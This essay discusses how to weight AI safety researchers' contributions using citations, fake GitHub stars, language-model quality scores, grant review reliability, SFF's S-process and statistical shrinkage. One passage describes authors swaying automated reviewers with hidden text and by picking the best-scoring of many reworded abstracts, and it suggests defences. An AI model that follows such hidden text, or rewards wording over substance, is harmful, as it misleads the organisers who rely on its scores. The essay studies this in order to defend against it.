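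Fake stars attracted some real stars for about two months. A 1 percent increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07 percent more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36 percent for a similar increase in real stars. After two months the association turned slightly negative. Buying stars is therefore a poor way to build a community of users, but it could still help someone who is about to apply for a grant.

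Hao He and colleagues only flagged projects with at least 50 suspected fake stars, because sellers often have a minimum order of that size. A safety tool might have 40 stars, so someone could double that number with fake ones without reaching the threshold. The number of other packages that depend on a tool is harder to fake than its stars, and more informative. Of the 738 published software packages linked to projects with fake-star campaigns, 70 percent had no other package in the same registry that depended on them.

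### Quality scores from language models

Language models can score papers too new to have citations. For *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), Mike Thelwall had a small version of ChatGPT score 96,800 articles from the 2021 REF five times each. He reports that in most fields ChatGPT's scores correlate more strongly with human judgements than some citation indicators do, and that averaging several scores for the same article improves the results.

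The human judgements in this test were departments' average scores. The REF destroys its scores for individual articles, so researchers use the departmental average as a stand-in (*Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, 2026). Every article from a department has the same target score. A model could do well by recognising the topics and writing style of strong departments, without being able to tell the best paper in a department from the worst.

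Another reason to doubt ChatGPT's scores is that, in Thelwall's earlier work, they matched human scores best when the model received only the title and abstract, and less well when the full text was added. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that the model is guessing a plausible score rather than evaluating the research. A guess can still be useful, as a citation count can, but it won't reveal an error in a proof.

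Models also do better at sorting papers into broad groups than at grading them. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) tested several models on papers that experts had assessed after publication. Some were good at telling recommended papers from the rest, especially after training on examples, but they were much worse at reproducing the experts' ratings or reasons. This is a problem for quality weights, which depend on *how much* better one paper is than another. Even if a model predicted the REF's star ratings perfectly, those ratings wouldn't measure that.

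A model can appear more accurate than experts at picking the better of two research reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of machine-written reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58 percent of the time. If one report in each pair is better and the experts and the model make mistakes independently, these figures imply that an expert picks the better report 70 percent of the time and the model 95 percent. But with only ten pairs, the margin of error on the 68 percent runs from 54 to 80 percent, so the model could be picking the better report as little as 60 percent of the time. The result also may not apply to other kinds of research. On Anthropic's benchmark of safety proposals, Claude Fable 5's best score was 60 percent.

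Different models score papers differently, as *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found with more than 1,000 economics papers. GPT-4o rated AI-written papers moderately higher than papers from unranked journals, and the other models didn't. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a more general bias towards machine-written papers in simulated peer review. When people looked at 15 of the pairs where the models had most strongly favoured the machine-written paper, they preferred the human-written paper 57 percent of the time and the machine-written one 33 percent. As AI agents write more safety research, automated scores could give too much weight to AI-written papers, which most need a human check.

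A better test would use papers with several public expert ratings. The Unjournal, a nonprofit that pays experts to evaluate research publicly, asks them for ratings with ranges, so an analyst can check whether a model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. But most of its papers are in economics and social science, and agreement there wouldn't show that a model can judge alignment research.

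Conferences have been more cautious. In 2025 ICLR ran a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews, in which a language model pointed out vague or mistaken comments to the reviewers. Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added a machine-written review, without a score or recommendation, to the human reviews. Both trials tested whether models can help reviewers, not whether a model's score can replace theirs.

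Some authors have already tried to sway automated reviewers, for instance by including text that human readers don't see. Organisers can screen for that, but an author can also use the scoring model to choose her wording. Suppose small changes in wording typically move a paper's score up or down by 0.2 stars. An author who writes 20 versions of her abstract, scores them all and submits the best will gain almost 0.4 stars on average, without changing the research. This costs a few cents, and the submitted paper shows no sign of it. An organiser can make this harder by keeping the instructions secret, averaging the scores of several different models, and having people read a random sample of the highest-scoring papers.

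## Funders' grant decisions and review scores

An analyst could use grant records instead of collecting new ratings, since they are often public and cover many people. A funder who reads a proposal, phones the references and then pays out $300,000 has usually taken more care than someone filling in a survey. Conference decisions could be used in the same way, since each is based on scores from several reviewers who have read the paper.

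### What a grant record leaves out

A grant record always shows that the funder chose to pay the recipient. People without a grant may have been rejected, never applied, or not needed the money. Most funders don't name the applicants they reject, so the records usually don't show which. Many safety researchers work for AI companies and therefore seldom appear in grant records. An analyst who gives weight 0 to anyone without a grant would give a company's whole safety team no weight. It is better to leave those weights blank and estimate them some other way.

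The size of a grant mostly reflects the project's cost. Suppose one team needs $1 million for computing power and a mathematician needs $80,000 for a salary. Even if a year of work from each is equally useful, weighting by dollars counts the team's work 12.5 times as much as the mathematician's. Dividing each grant by the project's budget corrects for cost, but the result is the share of the budget that the funder covered, which depends on how many other donors there were.

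A grant proposal's review score is the closest thing funders have to a quality weight, because reviewers usually score proposals on merit, but funders rarely publish these scores. The best evidence on how far such scores can be trusted comes from biomedical funding and machine learning conferences, where researchers have had the same work reviewed more than once.

### How far reviewers agree

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and examined how 43 reviewers rated 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about which applications were better. One reason was that reviewers had no common rule for turning criticisms into scores. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that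 each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

Discussion made the panels look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. In the experiment on the 2018 AI safety grants, participants' estimates also converged after discussion, but there was no second group to compare them with.

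Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, collected about 26 reviews for each of 48 NIH proposals. They estimate that the average of three reviewers' overall impact scores has a reliability of 0.2, so consistent differences between proposals account for a fifth of the variation in those averages. They estimate that a reliability of 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

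Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. They agreed least about the project's significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. The investigator score resembles a skill weight and the significance score a relevance weight, so panels probably judge relevance less consistently than skill. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judge investigators by counting their papers and grants, which would make the scores reliable but not necessarily valid.

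These figures are low partly because the proposals were all fairly good. NIH eventually funded all 48, half of them only after the applicants had revised them. Reliability is

V / (V + N)

where V is the variance in true quality and N is the variance of the noise. If both are 1, reliability is 0.5. If an organiser then keeps only the best fifth of the proposals, V falls to 0.22 and the same reviewers, making the same errors, have a reliability of 0.22/1.22 = 0.18. A panel that can't rank the finalists may still be able to sort the whole pile.

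Studies of full pools of applications find better agreement between reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement between expert reviewers of proposals for EU research fellowships and training networks, even before the reviewers discuss the proposals.

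Adjusting for reviewers who always score harshly would achieve little in the Norwegian data, because reviewers' stable habits explained only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Hand-picked specialists agreed slightly less than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that they would agree more.

### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

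| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two full sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but its decisions did not become noticeably more or less consistent. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since many papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. Disagreement in 2021 falls from 23 to 16 percent if we count the committees as agreeing when one rejected a paper and the other marked it as an acceptance that could be dropped, or when one accepted a paper and the other marked it as a rejection that could be reversed.

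The top honours were the noisiest part. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. An analyst who gives extra weight to papers chosen for a talk is therefore adding mostly noise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found something similar for grants. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. (Part of this is arithmetic, because when most applications fall below the line, even careless reviewers will often agree to reject.)

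Cortes and Lawrence corrected the 2014 scores for reviewers' harshness and split them into a part that all of a paper's reviewers shared and a part that was one reviewer's own opinion. The two parts were about equal. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees, but equal parts imply a correlation of 0.5 between two single reviewers and therefore 0.75 between averages of three. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, as members of the NIH panels seem to have done. If so, part of what they shared was the committee's opinion rather than the paper's quality.

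Repeating such experiments every year would be expensive. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead simulates a second committee using observational data from ICLR. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation reproduces the 23 percent disagreement found in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Funders could therefore use this method to estimate how many of a safety researcher's ICLR acceptances were due to luck.

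### What noise does to the funded group

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, scores have a reliability of 0.3, and a funder pays for the top 20 percent by score. The funded projects' scores average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are independent of quality, the correlation between score and quality is the square root of the reliability, so the funded projects' true quality averages

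1.40 × √0.3 = 0.77

standard deviations above the mean.

| Reliability | Average true quality of funded projects | Share of them truly in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 57% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 100% |

The rejected projects aren't as bad as their scores either. With a reliability of 0.3, their true quality averages 0.19 below the mean, while their scores average 0.35 below.

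To turn this into weights, the analyst has to decide how much more a project contributes when its quality is one standard deviation higher. If it contributes three times as much, the uncorrected gap of 1.75 standard deviations between funded and rejected projects makes a typical funded project worth 3^1.75 = 6.8 typical rejected ones. The correction reduces the gap to 0.96 standard deviations and the ratio to 2.9. Weights based on grants without this correction will exaggerate the differences between people, and more so the noisier the panel was.

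Even the corrected figure is optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that whatever reviewers agree on is quality. If they agree because they all admire the same famous laboratory, their shared bias raises the measured reliability without making the scores a better measure of quality.

### Whether better scores predict better research

The largest test of grant review covers 137,215 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Economists matched each grant to the papers that acknowledged it within five years and counted those papers' citations up to 2013. NIH gives applications a percentile score, with 0 the best. Among grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, a score one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications.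 Without the controls for the applicant's record, the gap in citations was 20 percent. Because most of the gap remained with those controls, reviewers must have known something about the projects that the economists couldn't have learned from a CV.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variance in citations. A random grant from the more cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less cited half 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations.

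Part of the difference comes from the restricted range. The standard deviation of scores is about 10 points in the full data but under 6 in the top 20. Even if each point predicts as much as before, the share of variance explained falls by about 70 percent because the scores differ less. Fang and colleagues can reply that a funder who only chooses among the top 20 needs to know how well scores predict within that group.

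The two analyses also measure different things. In Fang and colleagues' own figures, each point of score goes with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so grants 10 points apart differ by 96 citations. That is a large gap when the median grant has about 128. It explains so little of the variance because citations vary enormously from grant to grant for other reasons. A score is thus a poor guide to any one grant and a fair guide to the average of several hundred. (The raw slope is probably too steep, since citations per paper rose over the period while funding became more competitive.)

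The favourable and unfavourable analyses imply almost the same quality weights. With all the controls in place, a grant that scored 20 has about 21 percent fewer expected citations than one that scored 5. If contribution is proportional to citations, the grant that scored 5 gets a weight of 1 and the one that scored 20 gets 0.79. This difference is small compared with the relevance weights in the CAIS models, which differ by a factor of 100, so nobody needs to fine-tune weights among funded projects by their scores.

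The NIH data include only funded applications, so they can't be used to answer the larger question of how much better funded projects are than rejected ones. Adding rejected applications wouldn't be enough, because a project that gets no money will produce less, however good it was.

Conference papers avoid this problem, because a rejected paper already exists and can be published elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. For these papers, review scores had a correlation of 0.22 with later citations (on a logarithmic scale). For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The NIH economists instead found the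 clearest link between scores and citations among the very best applications. The narrower range of scores among accepted papers may partly explain their weak correlation, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

### Specialists who know more and favour their own

In a small field, the people best able to judge a proposal often work on the same topic, which can bias them. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined this trade-off at NIH. Bias raises the scores of all proposals in a reviewer's own area, good or bad, while expertise widens the gap between the scores of good and bad proposals. Li found both effects, and the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so replacing specialists with impartial outsiders might have made NIH's decisions worse.

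This result may not carry over to AI safety. Li could judge quality by later outcomes that people in many areas produce. If two camps disagree about which dangers are real, a specialist's higher score for her own area could reflect bias or better knowledge, and later citation counts will not show which. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Li also points out that a field that looks like a club can deter people from entering. Those people never apply, so they are also missing from the list of rejected applicants.

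### The S-process

The most detailed public record of grant decisions in AI safety comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. It uses the "S-process", short for "simulation process". According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, evaluators called recommenders read the applications and work with the donors in a shared app over a series of meetings.

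Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do. She sets the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The donor draws similar curves showing how much he values deferring to each recommender. Recommenders can revise their curves after discussing them. The app simulates how the money would flow under different assumptions.

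For example, suppose a recommender has $1 million. She thinks the first dollar to group A is worth 10 units and that the value falls in a straight line to 0 at $500,000. For group B it starts at 4 and reaches 0 at $2 million. She should give each dollar to whichever group has the higher value at that point, until the two are level:

- A gets $364,000, and the average dollar is worth 6.4 units
- B gets $636,000, and the average dollar is worth 3.4 units
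- the last dollar to either is worth 2.7 units

B receives almost twice as much money although A does almost twice as much good per dollar. The curves would rank the two correctly, unlike the grant sizes. The curves also give the average value, which an analyst needs to calculate effective effort, and the value of the next dollar, which a funder needs. Both values are on a ratio scale, provided that the recommender thinks of her units that way.

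The public sees only the dollars. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommendations from twelve recommenders, six in a Main Track and three each in tracks for freedom and fairness. A simulated recommender, built from the average of everyone's curves, allocated some money too. A few of the results, in thousands of dollars:

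| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (forecasting) | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR AI (technical research) | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (policy research) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| AI Safety Camp (training) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

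The Freedom Track gave MIRI 4.3 times as much as the AI Futures Project, while the Main Track gave MIRI only 3 percent as much as the AI Futures Project. If dollars were used as weights, MIRI's weight relative to the AI Futures Project would differ between the tracks by a factor of more than 140. A grant of 0 needn't mean that a track's recommenders thought an organisation was worthless. Once one recommender has funded a group, the others see less value in giving it another dollar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* (2021), the process generally favours whatever at least one recommender is excited to fund. That may be a sensible way to run a portfolio, but it means that a large total can come from one or a few enthusiastic recommenders.

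Other features of the 2025 round also changed grant amounts for reasons unrelated to applicants' merit. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track recommended $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. An organisation's total therefore depended heavily on which recommenders liked it and how much Tallinn trusted them.

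### What other funders publish

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, has had its managers vote on a scale from −5 to 5 and compared the average with a threshold. Negative scores are useful because they let managers mark projects they think would do harm. But a score of 4 doesn't mean a project is twice as good as one that scores 2. The fund doesn't routinely publish the votes. Coefficient Giving lists the recipient and amount of its grants, often with a short description, but doesn't list scores. The US National Science Foundation publishes the amount and an abstract for each award, but keeps the reviews and the rejected proposals confidential.

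An outsider in 2026 can therefore learn who received money and how much, which gives only crude weights. Funders could produce far better weights from the information they already hold. A funder could send a random tenth of its applications to two groups of evaluators, as NeurIPS did with its paper submissions, and publish the reliability of its scores without naming applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could publish the average and spread of its recommenders' curves for each type of work.

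### Going back to old grants

In 2021 Sempere retrospectively evaluated 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019, using only public information. He judged that six had gone better than expected, five as well as expected, three worse than hoped, and three had failed. He found too little information to judge the remaining six, which had received 36 percent of the money. The success rate is therefore 11 out of 17 if those six are excluded, or 11 out of 23 if they are counted as failures. Because the grants were rated against expectations, a long shot that achieved a little can rate higher than a solid project that fell short of expectations but was worth more.

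In early 2024, the consultancy Arb Research took a different approach to AI Safety Camp by surveying and tracing past participants. It estimated that 5 to 10 percent had become safety researchers who wouldn't otherwise have done so, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. At that cost, the Freedom Track's $200,000 would produce between 7 and 17 researchers. The other tracks' recommenders recommended nothing the following year. They may have doubted the estimate, which relies partly on people's own accounts of what they would have done without the camp, or thought the researchers' topics had little relevance. Arb's figure counts every researcher equally, so it still needs to be weighted by quality.

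The Unjournal's paid evaluators give a 90 percent interval with each rating, so an analyst can see whether two evaluators really disagree. As in Sempere's experiment with AI safety grants, intervals that don't overlap suggest that one evaluator was overconfident or that the two answered different questions. The ratings are percentiles, however, so an analyst who wants weights would also have to ask for ratios. Because of the subjects it covers, The Unjournal is more useful to AI safety as an example to follow than as a source of weights.

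### Shared advisers and known tastes

A researcher with grants from four funders looks better established than one with a single grant, but how much better depends on whether the funders decided independently. In one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants worked at the same time with different recommenders, but they had similar applicants and the same largest donor. Coefficient Giving has helped fund a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems. Funders also phone the same few experts for references.

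If each funder's score has a reliability of 0.3, averaging two independent scores raises it to 0.46. If half of the noise is shared, for example because the funders consult the same people, averaging two scores raises it only to 0.36, and averaging any number of scores can't raise it above the 0.46 that two independent scores reach.

Applicants also learn what funders like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names most of its recommenders, several of whom write publicly about their views, and the 2025 results show which track had the most money to give. An applicant can flag her project for that track and word it to suit. But publishing names also lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest. For instance, two of the six Main Track recommenders help run MIRI, which received only $46,000 from that track.

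Using funders' own decisions to evaluate them is circular. If a donor never supports theoretical work, weights based on his grants would put every theorist at 0. Anyone who audited him with those weights would find that all his money had gone to the most productive people in the field, however good the theorists were. Only weights from another source could show that he had neglected good work.

Defenders of grant decisions reply that funders know things outsiders can't see, such as unpublished results, frank references and how the last grant went, and that donors lose their own money when they choose badly. The NIH data give the first point some support. NIH staff funded about 1 percent of the grants despite scores worse than 50, which is far outside the normal range. These projects earned more citations than their scores predicted, so the staff probably knew something that the panels' scores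 didn't reflect.

Funders face weaker consequences for bad judgment than investors do. A bad investor finds out when the company fails, but someone who funds research on future AI systems may wait decades to learn whether it helped, and a recommender who is spending someone else's money loses nothing directly. A grant is good evidence that a careful person thought the work was worth its cost at the time. The decision may also rest on private knowledge, such as a reference's opinion or an unpublished result. These deserve different weights, so an analyst would do better to ask the funder which facts changed the decision.

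## Combining the evidence into a range of weights

An analyst with a panel's answers, some citation counts and a list of grants still has to turn them into weights. She can do this in seven steps:

1. Fix the decision and the marginal unit, such as one more year of a core researcher's work.
2. Pick a method for each factor.
3. Measure how reliable the results are.
4. Shrink the noisy weights towards the average.
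5. Multiply the factors.
6. Vary the inputs that people dispute.
7. Publish a range, along with the data and the rules.

After the first step, the analyst can judge how much effort to put into the others. If the next researcher will resemble the average one, the weights cancel and the analyst can skip the remaining steps.

### A method for each factor

| Method | What it measures | Factor it suits | Cheapest attack | Rough cost |
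|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Considered opinion of chosen experts | Relevance, one view at a time | Choosing friendly panellists | 5 to 12 experts for a day or two |
| Paired comparisons | Opinion of how many times better one work is than another | Skill within a topic | Giving one extreme ratio | 3 to 5 hours per work |
| Peer ratings | Standing among colleagues | Skill, averaged within each camp | Trading high ratings | Minutes per rater |
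| Citations | Attention from other authors | Skill of large groups | Asking friends for citations, or buying them at $6 each | An afternoon with a database |
| Adoption metrics | Usefulness to today's users | Skill in applied work | Downloading one's own package thousands of times | Hours to days |
| Language model scores | How good a text looks to the model | Rough sorting of new papers | Rewording the abstract | Cents per paper |
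| Funders' decisions | One funder's opinion, mixed with the project's cost | Skill, among that funder's applicants | Wording a proposal to suit known tastes | Free if public |

Relevance has the fewest good measures, since citations, downloads and grants are only weak evidence of it. It makes sense for experts to spend most of their time judging relevance, and to assess skill with methods that need less of it.

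### Measuring reliability

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each rating as the sum of an overall average, the group's true deviation from that average, the rater's general harshness or generosity, and noise. The ICC is the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of the true values and noise.

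Quality weights are ratios, so the analyst should take logarithms before calculating it. Suppose two raters give five groups these weights:

| Group | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/3 | 9 |
| E | 1/9 | 1/9 |

In logarithms to base 3, the first rater's answers are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the second's are 1, 0, −1, 2 and −2. With k raters, the estimate is

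ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

B is k times the variance of the groups' average ratings, which is 2 × 1.75 = 3.5. W is the variance that remains after removing the differences between groups and between raters, which is 1.5. The ICC is therefore 2/5 = 0.4.

If the second rater had given every group a ninth of these weights, the ICC would still be 0.4, because the ratios between her weights would be the same. A stricter version of the ICC, which counts a rater's harshness as noise, would fall to 0.24. The first version suits quality weights if every rater judges every group, because a factor common to all of a rater's weights cancels. If raters choose which groups to judge, as in the 2025 survey of AI safety priorities, a harsh rater lowers the weights of only the groups she judges, so the analyst needs the stricter version.

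Five groups and two raters are far too few for a real estimate. The 95 percent interval around this 0.4 runs from below zero to about 0.9. With thirty groups and three raters, it would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

Most of the disagreement in the example is about group D. The two raters may belong to rival camps, one of which considers D's topic useless. The ICC would count that dispute as noise, so in a divided field the analyst should calculate the ICC separately for the raters in each camp.

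### Shrinking noisy weights

A group with a very high rating is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky with its raters. Kelley's equation, which Wainer (2000) discusses for test scores, corrects for the luck by moving each score towards the average:

best estimate = reliability × rating + (1 − reliability) × average

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the average rating is 0 and a rating of 10 times the average is 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the best estimate for a group rated at 10 times the average is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which converts back to 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the average. A group rated at a tenth of the average moves up to about 0.4 times the average.

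The shrinkage has to use the reliability of the number being shrunk. If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of three raters with independent errors has a reliability of 0.67, so a group with an average rating of 10 gets a weight of 4.6 after shrinkage.

The charity evaluator GiveWell proposed the same correction for cost-effectiveness estimates in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The correction averages the estimate with the value expected beforehand, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The estimate's share in that average equals its reliability.

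The post's simplest example is a beer-rating site that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so a beer with five 5-star reviews scored 4.1. Ten is the right number if a single review has a reliability of 1/11, so an analyst who measures reliability can calculate the number instead of guessing it. The site gave no reason for choosing ten. GiveWell's author believed the site had once used a larger number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

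Kelley's equation is exact if the logarithms of the true weights follow a bell curve and the errors are equally large for strong and weak groups. *On priors*, an essay about the effectiveness of charitable interventions, considers two distributions most reasonable: the log-normal, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, and the Pareto, which has more extreme values. The choice matters most for exceptional groups. With a reliability of 0.4, the log-normal rule divides a rating of 10 by 4 and a rating of 1,000 by 63. Under a Pareto distribution, the analyst would divide all high ratings by roughly the same factor.

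Shrinkage also treats some groups unfairly. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, points out that the method conflicts with some traditional assumptions of test theory, including the assumption that a person's errors average out to zero. A group with a true weight of 10 would get a shrunken weight of around 2.5 however often the raters repeated the exercise. The method minimizes error across the whole field but produces larger errors for the groups furthest from the average.

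Another choice is which average to shrink ratings towards. Suppose two researchers both have a rating of 10, but the average is 1 in the first researcher's camp and 4 in the second's. Shrinking each rating towards the camp's average gives 2.5 and 5.8, so equal ratings produce unequal weights. GiveWell had the same difficulty, since it could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities. In a field with rival camps, the average for the whole field is the safer choice, because the camp averages come from the same disputed ratings.

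### How errors multiply

Suppose an analyst knows a group's relevance to within a factor of 3 and its skill to within a factor of 2, both with 90 percent confidence. If the errors are independent, their squares add up on the logarithmic scale:

√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) = 1.30, and e^1.30 = 3.7

She therefore knows the product to within a factor of about 3.7. If both errors were as large as possible and in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 6. If she measured skill perfectly, the product would still be uncertain by a factor of 3. Narrowing the uncertainty in relevance to a factor of 2 would help more, reducing the uncertainty in the product to a factor of 2.7.

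Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001) explain in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* that when many independent influences multiply, the results tend towards a log-normal distribution. This distribution is skewed, so its mean is higher than its median. If a weight is equally likely to be 3.7 or 1/3.7, its middle value on the logarithmic scale is 1 but its mean is 2.0, because the high value is 2.7 above 1 and the low value is only 0.73 below it. For a log-normal weight with a 90 percent interval from 1/3.7 to 3.7, the mean is 1.37 times the median.

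Effective effort is a sum, so it needs means. Averaging the logarithms of several answers estimates the median, as Ruczinski's *Lecture 14* shows for distributions that are symmetric on the logarithmic scale. The shrunken weight of 2.5 is also a median. If one standard deviation of the true weights is a factor of 3, the mean of the analyst's updated distribution for the group's weight is 3.6, and the mean weight in the whole field is 1.8 times the field's median. The group's weight relative to the average member is therefore 3.6/1.8 = 2.0, which is the figure to use for a marginal unit.

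Asking more raters reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependence between sources can greatly reduce the value of adding more. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for how many independent experts a panel of J is worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × correlation between errors)

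If each rater is typically off by a factor of 3, the average of twelve independent raters' estimates, taken on a logarithmic scale, is typically off by a factor of 1.4. If the raters' errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by a factor of 2.2, which is only as accurate as 1.8 independent raters would be. Adding more raters with the same correlation can't make the average more accurate than that of two independent raters.

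Shared errors are common. For one expert panel, Cooke and Kallen recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the truth, and found that all the experts' errors were positively related. In Broomell and Budescu's model, correlated information is a major cause of agreement between experts. In AI safety, people who read the same forum and the same few papers will share many errors. An outsider who knows somewhat less may therefore improve a panel more than another leading insider.

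The ICC can't reveal this problem. If every rater overrates the same fashionable topic, the ICC rises and the analyst shrinks the weights less.

### The same field under two views

In the invented field of 100 researchers, suppose a second group of experts agrees with the first about everyone's skill but disagrees about the danger. This second group gives the core's topic a relevance of 0.1 and the middle's topic a relevance of 1.

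| Group | People | Skill | Relevance, first view | Relevance, second view | Effective effort, first view | Effective effort, second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| Middle | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| Fringe | 30 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole field | 100 | | | | 68 | 57 |

The total falls by only 16 percent, but the core's share of effective effort falls from 59 percent to 7 percent. One more member of the core goes from adding 2.9 times as much effective effort as the average member to adding 0.35 times as much, while one more member of the middle goes from 0.74 to 1.75 times. Whether it is better to hire for the core or the middle therefore depends on which of the two views is right.

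### Whether to average the views

The case for averaging is that a funder has one budget. If she thinks each view has a 50 percent chance of being right, her best estimate of a topic's relevance is the average of the two views' estimates. If she is given two sets of weights instead, she still has to combine them, and she may do it badly in her head. Listing the views side by side can also suggest that they are equally credible, even if one has far better arguments.

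The main argument against averaging is that either group can come out worth more than twice as much as the other, depending on which is used as the unit. If the unit is a member of the core, a member of the middle is worth 0.25 under the first view and 5 under the second, for an average of 2.6. If the unit is a member of the middle, a member of the core is worth 4 under the first view and 0.2 under the second, for an average of 2.1.

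Philosophers and charity researchers call this the two envelopes problem. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* discusses it for comparisons of welfare between species, and *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* raises a closely related problem for claims that one cause is many times as good as another. Geometric means avoid the contradiction because they make a member of the middle worth 1.1 members of the core from either starting point. But, as with ratings of research works, they don't give the expected value.

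*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues that anyone who takes such an average has to state how value under one view compares with value under the other, and preferably justify the comparison. For the invented field, suppose one unit of effective effort does u times as much good if the second view is right as if the first is. If the two views are equally likely, another member of the core is worth (2 + 0.2u)/2 and another member of the middle is worth (0.5 + u)/2. The core is the better choice if u is below about 1.9, and the middle is better above that. A plain average of the relevance weights implicitly sets u to 1.

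An averaged weight also depends on whom the organiser puts on the panel. It can hide a conflict over goals, which more evidence wouldn't resolve. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that when committee members want incompatible things, a compromise that ignores the conflict can produce an incoherent metric, which is often worse than none. But he thinks structured discussion can sometimes lead to a compromise everyone accepts, so the camps should at least try to find out whether they disagree about facts or about goals.

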